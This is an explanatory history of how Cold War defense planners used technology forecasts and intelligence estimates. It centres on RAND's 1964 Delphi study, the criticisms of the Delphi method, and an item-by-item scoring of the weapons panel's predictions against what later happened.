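# How Cold War technology forecasts shaped defense planning and what they missed

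## Who forecast for the Pentagon and why planners needed forecasts

The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other openly during the Cold War, which began soon after the Second World War and ended with the Soviet collapse in 1991. But both spent heavily in case of war, above all on nuclear weapons and the aircraft, missiles and submarines to carry them. American officials had to choose those weapons years before anyone could use them, so they worked from forecasts by scientific panels, the research corporation RAND, the intelligence staffs of the Army, Navy and Air Force, and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA).

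Planners needed forecasts because of lead time, the years between the decision to buy a weapon and its entry into service, which was normally five to ten years for a major system. Suppose the Air Force orders a new bomber in 1955 and gets it in 1962. The bomber will serve for at least a decade, so its designers have to plan against the Soviet air defenses of 1970. In 1955 those defenses do not exist, and quite possibly nobody in Moscow has decided to build them. If the Air Force waits until it can see them, its response will arrive seven years late. Ordering more of the current bomber also relies on a forecast, that nothing important will change. A forecast's horizon is the number of years between making it and the date it refers to, which for this bomber is fifteen years, about twice the lead time.

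In *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting* (1977), Olaf Helmer used civilian examples to explain why planners need forecasts. A publisher starting a newspaper can rely on a survey of what readers like now, since their tastes will hardly change before the first issue. Someone growing trees has to guess whether people will want lumber or pulp decades later. Planners who aren't given a forecast will use their own, often without putting it into words. Helmer had helped invent the Delphi method, in which experts answer repeated anonymous questionnaires, so he was defending his own trade at a time when some of its customers had lost faith in it. Still, his point about private forecasts is hard to dispute. He also argued that a forecast may be worth having if it makes plans even slightly better on average than hunches would.

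### Two kinds of forecast

Planners used two easily confused products. One was the technology forecast, a statement that a technology will exist, or reach a given performance, by a given date. Marvin Cetron and Donald Smith, who worked in Navy laboratories, gave several in *Long Range Forecasting Methodology*, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research's proceedings of a 1967 symposium. They forecast, for example, that by 1980 ships' gas turbines could run with gas entering the turbine at 2,300°F. A forecaster can check such a claim with American engineers, against test results and past trends. The Navy could also influence the outcome, because progress on hotter turbines depends on spending on blade cooling.

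An intelligence estimate concerns what a rival has and what it will build. The Soviet Union kept its factories, budgets and plans secret, so analysts had to estimate three things. Capability is what Soviet industry could build, deployment is what Soviet forces had in the field, and intention is what Soviet leaders had decided to do. An analyst might work out from a factory's floor space that it could build a hundred bombers a year, and count forty on airfields, but still not know how many Soviet leaders wanted the next year, which the leaders themselves might not have decided.

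Technology forecasts and estimates of Soviet forces depend partly on each other. Anyone estimating Soviet missiles five years ahead has to assume something about what missiles will be able to do by then. But the two can be wrong in different ways. A technology forecaster can be right that a weapon is feasible even if the Soviet leadership never orders it, while a force estimate that included the weapon would be wrong.

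The main estimates in this history concerned missiles. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead between the Soviet Union and the United States in about half an hour. A launcher is a site that can fire a missile, usually an underground silo or a tube in a submarine. Analysts counted deployed forces in launchers because satellites can photograph silos under construction but not spare missiles in a warehouse. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) is meant to destroy incoming warheads. Multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) are warheads carried together on one missile, each of which goes to its own target, so a count of launchers no longer gives a count of warheads once missiles carry them.

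### From forecast to contract

Before a forecast could lead to a purchase, officers had to turn it into a requirement, a formal statement of what their service must be able to do. The Navy listed its General Operational Requirements in 29 categories, and research projects competed for money partly on how well they served those requirements.

Cetron and Smith, in the Air Force Office of Scientific Research volume, used made-up numbers to show how the Navy scored a project. Their example is a system to detect a submerged submarine 20 miles away. Officers who would use the equipment divide 100 points among the 29 categories by importance, and airborne anti-submarine warfare gets 5 of them. A specialist then rates how much the project would help in each category, from 0.2 for only saving money to 1.0 for making a radically new kind of mission possible. The detector gets 0.7 for airborne anti-submarine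 warfare, so it earns 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 points there. It scores a total of 11.4 over the five categories it helps.

Next a technical specialist judges the odds. Four teams try different approaches, and each has a middling chance of success, which the procedure sets at 0.5. The chance that at least one team succeeds is then

$$1 - (1 - 0.5)^4 = 0.9375$$

Multiplying 11.4 by 0.9375 gives an expected value of 10.7. Dividing that by 2, the project's cost in millions of dollars, gives a "desirability index" of 5.35, which officials could compare with the index of any other project.

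That number combines both kinds of forecast. The specialist's odds are a technology forecast, and the 100 points are a guess about future wars and enemies. Officers set the points for the years 1975 to 1980, because most of the exploratory work under way in 1967 would reach the fleet about then. The arithmetic is crude because it counts any chance between 30 and 80 percent as 0.5 and treats the four approaches as independent, which leaves out any shared obstacle that could defeat them all. Cetron and Smith offered the formula as an aid to judgment, and their form left room for other considerations. One box, headed "sacred cow?", let the evaluator record whether somebody powerful, from the President down, wanted the project.

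The service then put the project in its yearly budget request, the Secretary of Defense kept or cut it, the President sent the total to Congress, and Congress voted the money. From the early 1960s the Pentagon also projected forces and costs five years ahead. The intelligence agencies tried to finish their yearly estimates of Soviet forces in November or December, in time for the budget. Once the project was funded, the service signed a contract with a manufacturer, normally for development first and production later. By then the forecast behind the requirement could be several years old. Officials could revise the forecast with each new budget, but each year they had also spent more on the project.

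### RAND and the scientific panels

In a memorandum dated November 7, 1944, General Henry "Hap" Arnold, the head of the Army Air Forces, asked the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán how the service could keep the help of civilian scientists after the war. About ten years later, in an address to an Air Force audience, RAND traced both its own origin and that of the Scientific Advisory Board, a standing panel of outside experts, to that memorandum.

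The Pentagon also convened panels to study single questions. The mathematician John von Neumann led one that reviewed American missile programs for the Secretary of Defense. According to RAND's anniversary booklet *Project AIR FORCE 1946-1996* (1996), the panel heard RAND's findings in 1953 on whether an ICBM was feasible, and RAND followed with a report in February 1954. Unlike RAND's full-time employees, members of such panels had other jobs to go back to.

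Project RAND, whose name is short for "research and development", began as an Air Forces contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company. INFORMS's *RAND Corporation* dates its start to December 1945. The project's first assignment was to design a satellite, and RAND's *Our History* gives the deadline as three weeks. The report came out in May 1946, eleven years before anyone launched a satellite.

Housing RAND at Douglas created a conflict of interest, because RAND was to advise the Air Force on which weapons to prefer and Douglas sold it aircraft. In February 1948 the Air Force chief of staff approved a separation, and on May 14 RAND became a nonprofit corporation with its own trustees. It then needed working capital from a source other than its main customer. The Ford Foundation made an interest-free loan and guaranteed a bank loan, which provided $1 million, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's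 *Ford Helps Privatize RAND*. RAND's contract covered air warfare in general. Arnold had also secured RAND the right to start its own studies and to turn down Air Force proposals that did not suit its staff, freedoms that Invention & Technology's *How Rand Invented The Postwar World* calls remarkable.

The Air Force still paid for most of the work. In the same mid-1950s address, RAND reported that it was already studying, or planned to study, most of the problems the Air Staff had recently listed for research. RAND presented this as a sign that it understood the Air Force's needs, though it could also mean that RAND had come to think like the Air Force.

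In the best-known case, however, RAND challenged the Air Force's thinking. In 1951 the Air Force asked where to put new overseas bomber bases, expecting an answer suited to striking first. RAND's analysts replied that Soviet bombers could destroy such bases with little warning. They argued, against strong opposition, that the Air Force should worry first about whether its bombers could survive an attack and strike back. Carl Builder, the RAND analyst who recounted the episode in RAND's anniversary booklet, was sympathetic to RAND, but he admitted that new ideas had to get past skeptical colleagues and a nervous management before they reached the Air Force.

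RAND sent briefings, reports and formal recommendations to the Air Force's deputy chief of staff for development, and from there they went to whichever office could act on them. Alongside its satellite and missile work, RAND began publishing studies of the Soviet leadership in 1950.

### Intelligence staffs and the National Intelligence Estimate

People with access to secret evidence made most of the estimates of Soviet forces. The Army, Navy and Air Force each had an intelligence staff. These staffs knew weapons well, but each described a threat that its own service was asking Congress for money to meet. The CIA, which Congress created in 1947, had no bombers or divisions to fund, so it did not have the same stake in the estimates. In 1961 the Pentagon added the Defense Intelligence Agency, which took over much of the service staffs' work.

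In the autumn of 1950 General Walter Bedell Smith, the new director of central intelligence, set up an office in the CIA to write National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs). An NIE is the agreed written judgment of the US intelligence agencies on a question that matters to the President and his advisers, such as the size of Soviet missile forces over the next few years. A Board of National Estimates, usually about a dozen senior people with no administrative duties, supervised the work. William Langer, a Harvard historian, was its first head, and Sherman Kent led it from 1952 to 1967. The office produced more than 1,500 estimates before the CIA closed it in 1973 and gave the work to individual national intelligence officers.

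An estimate began with a request, often from the staff of the National Security Council. The board wrote a list of questions, the agencies sent in what they knew, and the board's staff wrote a draft. Agency representatives then argued over the draft paragraph by paragraph. Finally, the agency heads met to approve it, with the director chairing the meeting. An ordinary estimate took six to eight weeks, and a major one on Soviet forces could take six to eight months.

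The director had the final say over an estimate's text, even if every other agency disagreed, but he could not make them concur. An agency that lost the argument put its own view in a footnote. The intelligence chiefs of the three services did so even after 1964, when they became observers on the committee that approved estimates. A CIA description of the system treats their role as comparable to that of full members.

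Because agencies could dissent, they did not have to bargain their way to wording so vague that nobody could object to it. In the late 1950s, the board expected the Soviet Union to add modestly to its heavy jet bombers, while the Air Force dissented and expected a large increase. The board noticed that the Air Force also wanted a large fleet of B-52 bombers of its own at the time. Similarly, Army intelligence resisted estimates that a big war in Europe would turn nuclear, and a long non-nuclear war was the kind that would require a big army. Self-interest probably explains only part of this. Officers who had spent their lives in a service sincerely believed that the nation's safety depended on it, and the board was not always right.

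The wording of estimates also caused trouble. In March 1951 the agencies called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When the board asked its members what odds they had meant by that, their answers ranged from 20 to about 80 percent. Kent and a colleague then drew up a scale that tied words like "probable" to ranges of odds. Some drafters disliked the scale, and its use became more a habit than a requirement.

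### Dates, 1945 to 1991

- **1945–1947:** The Second World War ends. Project RAND begins. Congress creates the CIA and a separate Air Force.
- **1949:** The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb.
- **1950:** The Korean War begins. Smith introduces the NIE.
- **1952–1953:** The United States and then the Soviet Union test thermonuclear weapons, which are far more powerful than atomic bombs.
- **1954:** Von Neumann's panel reports, and the Air Force speeds up work on an ICBM.
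- **1957:** The Soviet Union tests an ICBM in August and launches Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. The "missile gap" begins, the mistaken American belief that the Soviet Union had or would soon have far more ICBMs. It lasts until 1961.
- **1959–1960:** The first American ICBM, Atlas, enters service. American satellites start to photograph Soviet territory.
- **1961:** Robert McNamara becomes Secretary of Defense.
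- **1962:** On September 19 the intelligence agencies approve an estimate on the Soviet military buildup in Cuba, which Kent (1964), in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, later reexamined. In October American aircraft photograph Soviet missiles there, and the Cuban missile crisis follows.
- **1964:** RAND publishes its long-range forecasting study.
- **About 1970:** The Soviet Union passes the United States in ICBM launchers. The first American missile with MIRVs, Minuteman III, enters service.
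- **1972:** The two countries sign the ABM Treaty, which limits missile defenses, and an interim agreement that freezes the number of missile launchers.
- **1979:** They sign a second agreement on strategic arms, SALT II, which the US Senate never ratifies.
- **1983:** President Reagan announces the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research program on defense against ballistic missiles.
- **1987:** A treaty bans American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range.
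- **1991:** The two countries sign START, a treaty that cuts their long-range nuclear forces, in July. The Soviet Union dissolves in December.

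## How the 1964 RAND study produced its forecasts

Scientific panels normally argue face to face. In these meetings, the person who talks most tends to sway the others, whether or not he knows most, and members are slow to give up positions they have taken in public. RAND's researchers devised the Delphi method to get a group's opinion without a meeting. Panel members answer a series of questionnaires anonymously, and between rounds the organizers send everyone a summary of the answers.

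RAND tried an early version of the Delphi method in the 1950s on a question about nuclear war. Seven experts had to choose the best industrial targets and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a set amount. Brown (1968) reports in *Delphi Process* that the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest fell from about 100 at the start to about 3 after five questionnaires. Nobody could check whether the closer estimates were also more accurate, and this doubt about the method persisted for the next twenty years.

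In 1963 T. J. Gordon, a RAND consultant, and Helmer used the method to forecast the long-range future. Their *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) looked ten to fifty years ahead. They argued, much as Helmer still did in 1977, that planners rely on somebody's intuition anyway, and they wanted to collect that intuition systematically from people who know the subject. They did not claim that the resulting dates were reliable. The paper also stated that its views were their own and not those of RAND or its sponsors.

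### The people who answered

Gordon and Helmer set up six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and future weapons. They approached about 150 people, and 82 returned at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 were RAND employees (35) or consultants (7). Most of the 82 were engineers (20), physical scientists (17) or mathematicians and logicians (14). The outsiders included Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, both known for science fiction. Only one of the 82 was a military officer, though two of the panels dealt with war.

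Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart, and returned an average of 14.5 per round, for a total of 348 across the six panels. In five of the panels, between 42 and 53 percent of the participants answered only one questionnaire. Participation was most consistent in the weapons panel, where 40 percent answered all four.

### One question from the first round to the last

In the first round, the members of the science panel listed inventions that they thought the world urgently needed and could have within fifty years. The organizers reduced the replies to 49 items. In the second round, each member divided 100 percent probability for each item among a series of periods, from the mid-1960s to after 2013. The organizers turned each reply into a single date, the year by which that member gave the item an even chance of having been achieved. Someone who put 20 percent on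 the years before 1980 and 30 percent on the 1980s has an even-chance date of 1990. The organizers then worked out the median, or middle, date for each item and the quartile range, which holds the middle half of the dates.

On 10 of the 49 items the members agreed well enough for the organizers to announce a consensus and simply invite objections. One was reliable weather forecasts, with a median of 1975 and a quartile range of 1972 to 1988. From the other 39 items, Gordon and Helmer picked 17 that they thought worth pursuing and dropped 22. Two that they kept were the chemical control of hereditary defects and the use of drugs to change personality. The panel's median dates, with the quartile ranges in brackets, moved like this:

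| Round | Control of hereditary defects | Personality drugs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2050 (1984–2050) |
| 3 | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1980–2033) |
| 4 | 2000 (1990–2010) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

In the third round the organizers asked members who had given unusually early or late dates for their reasons, and they sent everyone a summary before the fourth. A minority thought the control of hereditary defects would come late or never, because doctors could not reach the embryo to treat it and somebody would first have to learn to grow embryos outside the womb. For drugs, the minority expected a wait of fifty years or more, because research had barely begun and public hostility would slow it further. After reading the summary, the panel moved its median for drugs 17 years earlier.

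The quartile range of the forecasts for hereditary defects shrank from 51 years to 20, and the range for drugs shrank from 66 years to 20. But the questions had also changed. The drug item started as "popular use of personality control drugs" and ended as the widespread and socially accepted use of non-narcotic drugs, other than alcohol, to produce specific changes in personality. The heredity item started as chemical control over heredity in general and ended as the feasibility of correcting some defects, whether or not society accepted the practice. Some of the panel members had changed too. Gordon and Helmer could only conjecture that clearer wording had narrowed the ranges, and they were even less sure why the medians had moved.

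### How wide the ranges were

When a panel dated an item more than once, the final quartile range was typically five eighths as wide as the original. The typical ratio was 0.60 for the science panel, 0.61 for weapons, 0.63 for space and 0.73 for automation. These figures exclude items that the organizers dropped, some of them after the first answers were very far apart. Gordon and Helmer said they could not guess whether the panels would have converged on the dropped items.

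The ranges were still wide, and they grew with the horizon. On average the quartile range was about as long as the distance from 1964 to the median date, and the median sat about a third of the way along it. So if the median lies $x$ years ahead, the range runs from

$$x - \tfrac{1}{3}x = \tfrac{2}{3}x \quad\text{to}\quad x + \tfrac{2}{3}x = \tfrac{5}{3}x$$

For a median date of 2000, 36 years after 1964, the range is 24 to 60 years, or 1988 to 2024, and half of the experts named dates outside it. The Air Force's bomber arrives seven years after the order and has to cope with the defenses of year fifteen. If a panel's median date for a new defensive weapon is fifteen years off, the range is 10 to 25 years. A quarter of the experts then expect the weapon by the time the bomber has been in service for three years, and another quarter don't expect it until the bomber is at least 18 years old.

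The quartile range measures how much experts disagree with each other. To find out how unsure each expert was, Gordon and Helmer also asked three of the panels for the year by which an event had a 90 percent chance of happening. That date was typically 1.8 times as far off as the even-chance date, and generally between 1.6 and 2.0 times. At the typical ratio, an event with an even chance by 1984, twenty years ahead, would reach a 90 percent chance in 2000. The 90 percent date helps a planner who wants to be nearly certain that his own side's technology will be ready. A planner worried about a rival's weapon would want the year by which it had a 10 percent chance, but Gordon and Helmer did not ask for that.

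### Secrecy and the weapons panel

The weapons panel proposed 58 developments and kept 32. A majority judged the rest too hard to build, too ineffective to be worth building, or both. Secrecy about new weapons also limited the panel's work. Members with access to classified details had to withhold them, and members without access did not know what laboratories were already working on. Gordon and Helmer thought that a classified inquiry would have produced more items and better dates.

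Secrecy probably did more harm to the weapons panel than it would have to a panel with a longer horizon. About half of the weapons panel's median dates fell within ten years, while half fell within about twenty years for space and automation and twenty-five for science. If the weapons dates were right, many of the weapons must already have been in development, given the usual lead times, so outsiders were guessing at facts that insiders could look up.

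Members of this panel gave two dates for most weapons, one at the normal pace of work and one under a crash program. For more than half of the weapons, they expected a crash program to cut the wait at least in half. In the last round they had to give a single date that allowed for the chance of a crash program, and these answers were typically about 30 percent less precise. For a few weapons, the new median was later than even the earlier normal-pace median. Gordon and Helmer's explanation was that members had mostly estimated when a weapon could be built, assuming without saying so that somebody would decide to build it, and that the dates moved later once members had to allow for that decision.

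### Whether a published forecast can stay true

One panelist objected that publishing a forecast can change the outcome. Gordon and Helmer gave the race to the Moon as an example. If experts announce that the Soviet Union is about to win, Americans who believe them may redouble their efforts and make the forecast false.

Their answer was that a consistent forecast exists all the same. Let $f(x)$ be the probability of an event once somebody has announced that the probability is $x$. If nobody takes any notice, $f(x)$ is the same whatever $x$ is. If the announcement is self-fulfilling, $f$ rises with $x$, and if it is self-defeating, $f$ falls. A forecast is consistent when

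$$f(x) = x$$

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the chance of a Soviet win is $f(x) = 0.9 - 0.5x$, where $x$ is the chance the experts announce. If they announce 0.9, Americans work so hard that the real chance drops to 0.45, and the forecast is wrong. If they announce 0.6, the real chance is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so the forecast is right.

Such a point always exists if $f$ has no sudden jumps. A probability can't be below 0 or above 1, so the graph of $f$ starts on or above the line $y = x$ and ends on or below it, so it must meet the line somewhere. The graph meets the line exactly once if $f$ is falling, but it can meet it several times if $f$ is rising, and then several different forecasts would each come true if announced.

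This answers the charge that forecasting is circular, but it gives a forecaster little practical help, because finding the right forecast $x$ requires knowing how people would react to every possible announcement. It also doesn't stop a respondent from slanting an answer in the hope of influencing events, as Gordon and Helmer conceded.

### The faults that Gordon and Helmer listed

Gordon and Helmer also acknowledged the study's other problems. They thought two months between rounds was too long, because people dropped out and circumstances changed in the meantime. Some members of the panel on war estimated the probability of a major war within ten years in both June 1963 and January 1964. None of them raised their estimate, and the typical member cut it by a fifth. The news, rather than the Delphi method, may have caused that drop.

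Many of the questions, "perhaps even a majority", were ambiguous, and some asked for a single date for a gradual change. One respondent complained that two people who agreed on every point of technology and politics could give dates at opposite ends of the range because they had read the question differently. Each panel also covered a field too large for any member to know fully, and volunteers from other panels diluted the expertise further. Gordon and Helmer suggested that respondents rate their own competence on each question.

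Gordon and Helmer took most seriously the objection that a median hides the unusual forecaster who turns out to be right. The exchange of reasons should protect dissenters, because the others have to consider their arguments, but Gordon and Helmer admitted that they had not pressed hard enough for minority reasons or let the panels criticize those reasons. They also wished they had included a panel on international relations, and they accepted that a study of this kind can't uncover unexpected breakthroughs, since it relies on what people can extrapolate from the present. In their defense, they argued that officials who rely on expert judgment without any system face the same problems, usually in a worse form.

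### Did agreement mean accuracy?

RAND could test whether feedback made estimates more accurate only on questions with known answers. In 1964 it gave staff members twenty almanac questions. One group answered four times and saw a summary of its answers between rounds, while a control group answered twice without seeing a summary. Members of the group with feedback agreed more closely, but Brown reported that their second-round estimates were no more accurate than the control group's.

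Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, described a much larger series run for the Air Force in 1968. Dalkey, who had worked with Helmer on the original method, paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to answer questions they could reason about without knowing the answer, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. Groups of 11 to 30 students answered, saw the group's median and quartiles, and answered again. The group's median moved closer to the truth on 89 questions, moved further away on 51, and did not change on 80. Students who answered again without seeing anyone else's figures did not improve.

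Dalkey's explanation was partly arithmetic. Students whose first answer was near the median tended to keep it, and they were more accurate on average than the students who changed theirs. When the others moved toward the middle, the group's average moved closer to the answers of those who had not changed, and so usually closer to the truth. But he found that the median influenced people's revisions much more than the true answer did. The spread of answers shrank a lot and the error only a little, and he concluded that the groups had converged too much.

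Two of Dalkey's other results bear on the 1964 study. Gordon and Helmer had hoped that exchanging reasons would help, but when Dalkey had one group write and read reasons while another saw only the figures, the reasons did not improve accuracy. He also found that students who rated themselves more competent were no more accurate than the whole group, though groups did answer questions well when their average self-rating was high.

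Almanac questions already have answers, unlike forecasts, so Dalkey and Brown (1971) repeated the test with real forecasts in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, this time for the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency. Eight groups totaling 151 students forecast economic, demographic and political figures one to six months ahead, and 32 of the questions later had usable answers. Of 128 group medians, 45 improved, 14 got worse and 69 stayed the same, but the average error fell by only about 4 percent.

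Feedback made the spread of answers a misleading guide to their accuracy. In the first round, groups that agreed closely tended to be right, with a correlation of 0.63 between spread and error. After feedback, the error had grown relative to the spread on 29 of the 32 questions, typically by a factor of 1.8. Agreement among experts who have seen the median is therefore weaker evidence than independent agreement, and the science panel's second-round range of 1984 to 2050 for personality drugs probably reflects what it knew better than the published range of 1980 to 2000. However, clearer wording accounts for some of that narrowing, and the 32 questions were answered by students forecasting months ahead, not experts forecasting decades ahead.

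### Sackman's attack and the defense

RAND itself published the harshest criticism. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and advised against using it until experiments had validated it. He made the full argument in his book *Delphi Critique* (1975), after reviewing about 150 Delphi studies. Most failed to meet the standards that psychologists apply to any questionnaire. Organizers seldom explained how they had chosen their experts, and they seldom tested their questions beforehand or compared the answers with events.

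Sackman called the agreement that Delphi produces "specious consensus" and compared it with a 1930s experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif. In a completely dark room, a fixed point of light seems to drift, and people who hear each other's estimates of the movement soon settle on a shared figure. Sackman thought Delphi panels did much the same once they had seen the median. The comparison explains the panels' agreement better than their accuracy. Sherif's subjects knew nothing about the light, but Dalkey's students had some relevant knowledge, and feedback moved their medians toward the truth more often than away from it.

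Sackman also doubted that the 1964 panels had needed experts. He asked his own graduate students to put the automation and science items in order of arrival, and their rankings typically correlated with the panels' at about 0.70. He admitted that this was a loose classroom exercise and that the students had about six more years of hindsight. Ranking events is also easier than dating them, since a person can guess that cheap desalination will come before telepathy without knowing when either will arrive.

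His complaint about effort is harder to answer. As a panelist in a Bell Canada study, he answered 207 questions in 65 minutes, about 19 seconds each, and had no confidence in his answers. He thought anonymity then let everyone avoid responsibility, because the organizer only reported what the panel thought, the panelists were nameless, and the customer could say he had followed the best advice available.

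Defenders of Delphi pointed to the RAND experiments and to some successful short-range predictions. Sackman replied that estimating a fact about the past has little to do with forecasting complex events decades ahead. In 1977 Helmer, without mentioning Sackman, offered a better kind of evidence, a comparison of old Delphi forecasts with what had happened since. By his account, about 60 percent of the events that panels had given a 60 percent chance of happening by the date of the check had happened. But the check he cited was published in 1970, so it could cover only about the first six years of forecasts that ran for decades. Kreling (1977), in *Should we trust the oracle?*, went back to the contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many of the contributors had become disillusioned with the whole project.

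### Who took the method up

The 1964 study influenced how other people made forecasts. Dalkey credited it with greatly increasing interest in Delphi, and in 1969 he guessed that organizations had finished, started or planned well over a hundred Delphi studies, most of them in industry. At TRW, an aerospace and electronics company, 27 technologists listed about 400 expected technical events, with dates, for the company's planners. Researchers in California had educators divide an imaginary $10 billion among proposed school reforms. Sackman cited a 1970 survey of 65 corporations in which 69 percent used expert panels and 26 percent of those, about a dozen firms, used Delphi.

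The Air Force's Office of Aerospace Research and its Systems Command, which developed and bought the service's weapons, also ran pilot forecasts with the Delphi method, and the Pentagon paid for the student experiments of 1968 and 1969. The applications that Brown and Dalkey described were forecasts, planning exercises and experiments, and neither of them connected a Delphi forecast to a weapon that a service later bought.

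## What the 1964 panels predicted and what happened

The dates that mattered to planners in 1964 have passed, so anyone can now compare the forecasts with events. Gordon did so in a handbook chapter on the Delphi method, written in or after 2008. He listed 13 forecasts as on target, including organ transplants, x-ray lasers and automated translation, and five as big misses, including fusion power and a landing on Mars. But he described the review as cursory, and he neither compared dates nor scored any of the weapons forecasts.

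In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a short look back for RAND, Bauman (2020) counted oral contraceptives among the forecast's successes. American regulators had approved the first one in 1960, four years before the forecast came out. Scoring the forecast therefore requires rules about dates and about things that already existed.

### A scoring rule

Most of the 32 weapons the panel kept had separate dates for the normal pace of work and for a crash program. A conditional date can be scored only if its condition was met, so the fairest one to use is the single date from the last round.

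Gordon and Helmer listed the weapons by the panel's median forecast date. About half of the dates fell within ten years, so the panel expected the first 16 weapons by about 1974. Gordon and Helmer also wrote short descriptions of the world in 1984 and in 2000. The 1984 description includes directed-energy weapons (beams of light, other radiation or particles), which are 24th on the list, so the panel also expected everything above them by 1984. The 2000 description includes missile defense by such beams, which is 28th.

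A weapon is rated "on time" if any country's forces had it in service by the predicted date, "late" if it entered service afterward, and "no" if no country is known to have fielded it. Prototypes don't count. If the panel specified an "effective" weapon, the weapon must also be able to do its job.

The panel gave each weapon an even chance of arriving by its forecast date, so about half should have arrived on time if the panel judged its own uncertainty well. If all of them had, it would suggest that the dates were too late.

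Any such score also depends on how the judges interpret vague wording. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, had the same trouble when it scored 100 forecasts for the year 2000 that Herman Kahn, formerly of RAND, and Anthony Wiener published in 1967. About 45 percent came true, but the judges found many too ambiguous to score with confidence.

### The weapons, item by item

The table covers 16 of the 32 weapons. It leaves out items that nobody could score, such as "economic showmanship", and most near-duplicates.

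| Weapon | Due by about | Score | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small nuclear weapons for ground troops | 1974 | On time | The US Army had nuclear artillery from 1953 |
| Miniature sensors for reconnaissance | 1974 | On time | American aircraft dropped sensors along supply trails in Laos from 1967 |
| Lasers for range-finding and illumination | 1974 | On time | American forces used lasers to guide bombs in Vietnam from 1968 |
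| Incapacitating biological agents | 1974 | On time | The United States already had them, and destroyed them in the early 1970s |
| Cheap rocket-type personal weapons | 1974 | No | An American firm sold a rocket pistol in the 1960s, but no army adopted it |
| Perishable arms for counterinsurgency | 1974 | No | No army is known to have fielded them |
| Orbiting reconnaissance station | 1974 | On time | The Soviet Union launched a crewed one in June 1974 |
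| Accurate correlation of intelligence by computer | 1974 | On time | American computers combined signals from the sensors in Laos |
| Longer-endurance aircraft, perhaps nuclear-powered | 1974 | No | No air force has fielded a nuclear-powered aircraft |
| Penetrating nuclear weapons for deep craters | 1984 | Late | The United States fielded one in 1997, having retired earlier types by 1960 |
| Automated battlefield, with computers and robot sentries | 1984 | Late | Artillery computers came around 1980 and armed robot sentries around 2010 |
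| Effective ground-launched missile defense | 1984 | No | The one American site ran for a few months in 1975 and 1976 |
| Deep-diving submarines that are hard to detect | 1984 | On time | A Soviet titanium submarine dived to about 1,000 meters in 1984 |
| Directed-energy weapons | 1984 | Late | The US Navy put a laser weapon on a ship in 2014 |
| Weather manipulation for military purposes | 2000 | No | The United States tried it from 1966 to 1972, without clear results |
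| Effective missile defense by directed energy | 2000 | No | A laser destroyed a test missile in 2010, and the Pentagon then ended the program |

Seven of the 16 weapons arrived on time, three came late and six never came. If the median dates were well judged, about half the weapons should have arrived on time, so the overall result was close. But six of the nine weapons due by about 1974 were on time, compared with only one of the seven due later, the submarine.

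Some of the six successes are also weak evidence of foresight. Before the panel met, ground troops already had nuclear weapons and the biological warfare stockpile already included incapacitating agents. American satellites had been photographing Soviet territory since 1960, so the reconnaissance station counts as a forecast only if the panel meant one with a crew. The panel also listed tear gas and incapacitating chemicals, both of which the US Army had in 1964, so the table could easily have included more successes of this kind.

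Scoring by service date also counts the panel's forecast of biological agents as correct, although President Nixon renounced them in 1969 and most countries have since signed a treaty banning them. Gordon and Helmer's description of 1984 includes non-lethal biological weapons in the arsenal. The panel was right that the weapons were feasible, but it did not foresee that governments would decide to give them up.

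### What the successes had in common

The clearest successes were the forecasts for lasers, small sensors and computers for intelligence work. The first working laser was built in 1960, so the panel was forecasting military use of a device three or four years old. In Laos, aircraft dropped microphones and vibration detectors beside North Vietnam's supply trails, and computers in Thailand combined the signals to estimate where trucks were. It is doubtful that the results were "accurate," the word the panel used, since intelligence analysts in Washington heavily discounted the Air Force's count of destroyed trucks.

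Gordon and Helmer also listed forecasts from the other panels that might matter for weapons. The space panel's median date for a worldwide satellite communication system was 1968, with a quartile range of 1967 to 1970. Commercial satellites covered the globe in 1969, and the Pentagon had launched its own first set in 1966. The panel's median date for unmanned craft able to inspect and destroy satellites was 1967, and a Soviet satellite destroyed another in a test in 1968. The science panel expected new materials for ultra-light construction by 1971, about when American fighters began flying with tail surfaces made of boron fiber.

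In each case somebody already had a working device or a funded program with a schedule. The space panel's ranges were very narrow for events less than 15 years away, and Gordon and Helmer attributed this to the firm timetable its members expected to keep. These forecasts are close to reports on work in progress. They were useful to planners who did not know about the work, but they don't show that experts can predict far beyond it.

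### What went wrong

The most important failure was the forecast about ballistic missile defense. Gordon and Helmer summarized the panel as expecting ground-launched missiles to be "quite effective" against ICBMs by 1984. The system the Army was proposing in the mid-1960s had a much smaller purpose. The President's Science Advisory Committee's *Proposed Army-BTL Ballistic Missile Defense System* described a defense against light or unsophisticated attacks, mainly from a future Chinese force, with a thin layer of high-altitude interceptors for the whole country and a limited number of short-range ones for the most valuable targets. Engineers had built interceptors by 1984, but their effectiveness also depended on how many warheads and decoys the Soviet Union would send, so the panel was forecasting a rival's choices as well as American technology.

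Beam weapons failed for a different reason. Physicists did not know whether lasers or particle beams could be made powerful enough, and more money did not settle the question quickly. President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative was about as close as the field came to a crash program. Four years after it began, and three years after the panel's date for directed-energy weapons, a study group of physicists found too little progress even to judge whether such weapons could work in a missile defense, according to The Scientist's *Physicists Question SDI Weapons*. The panel expected a crash program to halve the wait for most weapons, which is reasonable for engineering problems but not when nobody knows which experiment will succeed.

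Several of the study's panels considered weather control. The science panel's median forecast for substantially affecting regional weather at acceptable cost was 1990. A minority of the space panel expected that within 15 years people would be able to make certain clouds rain very reliably, because existing techniques were promising and efforts to expand them were under way. The weapons panel expected military use of weather control by 2000.

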